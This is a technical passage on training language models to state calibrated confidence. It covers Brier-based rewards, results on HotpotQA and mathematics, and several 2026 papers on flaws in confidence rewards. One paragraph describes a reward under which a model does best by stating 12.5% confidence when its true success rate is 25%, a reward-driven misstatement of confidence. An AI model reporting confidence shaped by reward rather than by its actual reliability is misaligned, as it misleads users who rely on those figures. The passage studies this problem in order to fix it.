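The Brier term lowered accuracy by at most a percentage point on the tasks used for training and greatly improved calibration. The model trained on HotpotQA for correctness alone had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37. Its calibration error equaled its error rate, as it would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. On unfamiliar tasks, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training.

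A model can have a low calibration error without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the trained model stated 62% confidence, roughly its accuracy, for every HotpotQA question, its calibration error would be near zero and its Brier score would be 0.24. Its actual score was 0.21, only slightly better. A random right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% would mean no ability to tell them apart. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the overall success rate, and a smaller part came from telling individual answers apart.

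On mathematics, a separate model trained to predict correctness was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 78% compared with 67%, but this approach requires running a second large model every time. Damani and colleagues matched the 78% by first fine-tuning their own model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but its accuracy on other tasks then fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's.

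The reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the HotpotQA model trained for correctness alone, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the uncertainty analysis, its error was still 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Even the full method left the model overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

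### Difficulties in training confidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a later paper on agents that use tools, points out a weakness of this reward in training. A right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The paper proposes a margin between right and wrong answers, so that a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can also only select among the confidence values that a model already produces. If a model outputs 90% or 95% after every answer, no sampled response includes 30%, so GRPO cannot reinforce that lower value. Similarly, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce when the model never solves a question.

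*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards and separate advantages, so that neither can distort the other. The confidence target mixes the group's accuracy with the response's own result. If two of eight responses are correct and the two parts are weighted equally, the target is 62.5% for a correct response and 12.5% for a wrong one. The confidence reward is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target. As a result, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating 12.5%, the more common target, although its true success rate is 25%.

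*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even with explicit calibration training, stated confidences tend to cluster at a few values, with right and wrong answers sharing the same ones. The paper attributes this to having the model write its confidence as text. Its method, CREDO, reads a confidence value from the model without sampling words, so training can adjust that value directly. CREDO also weights each response by the gap between its confidence and its result. In the paper's tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.
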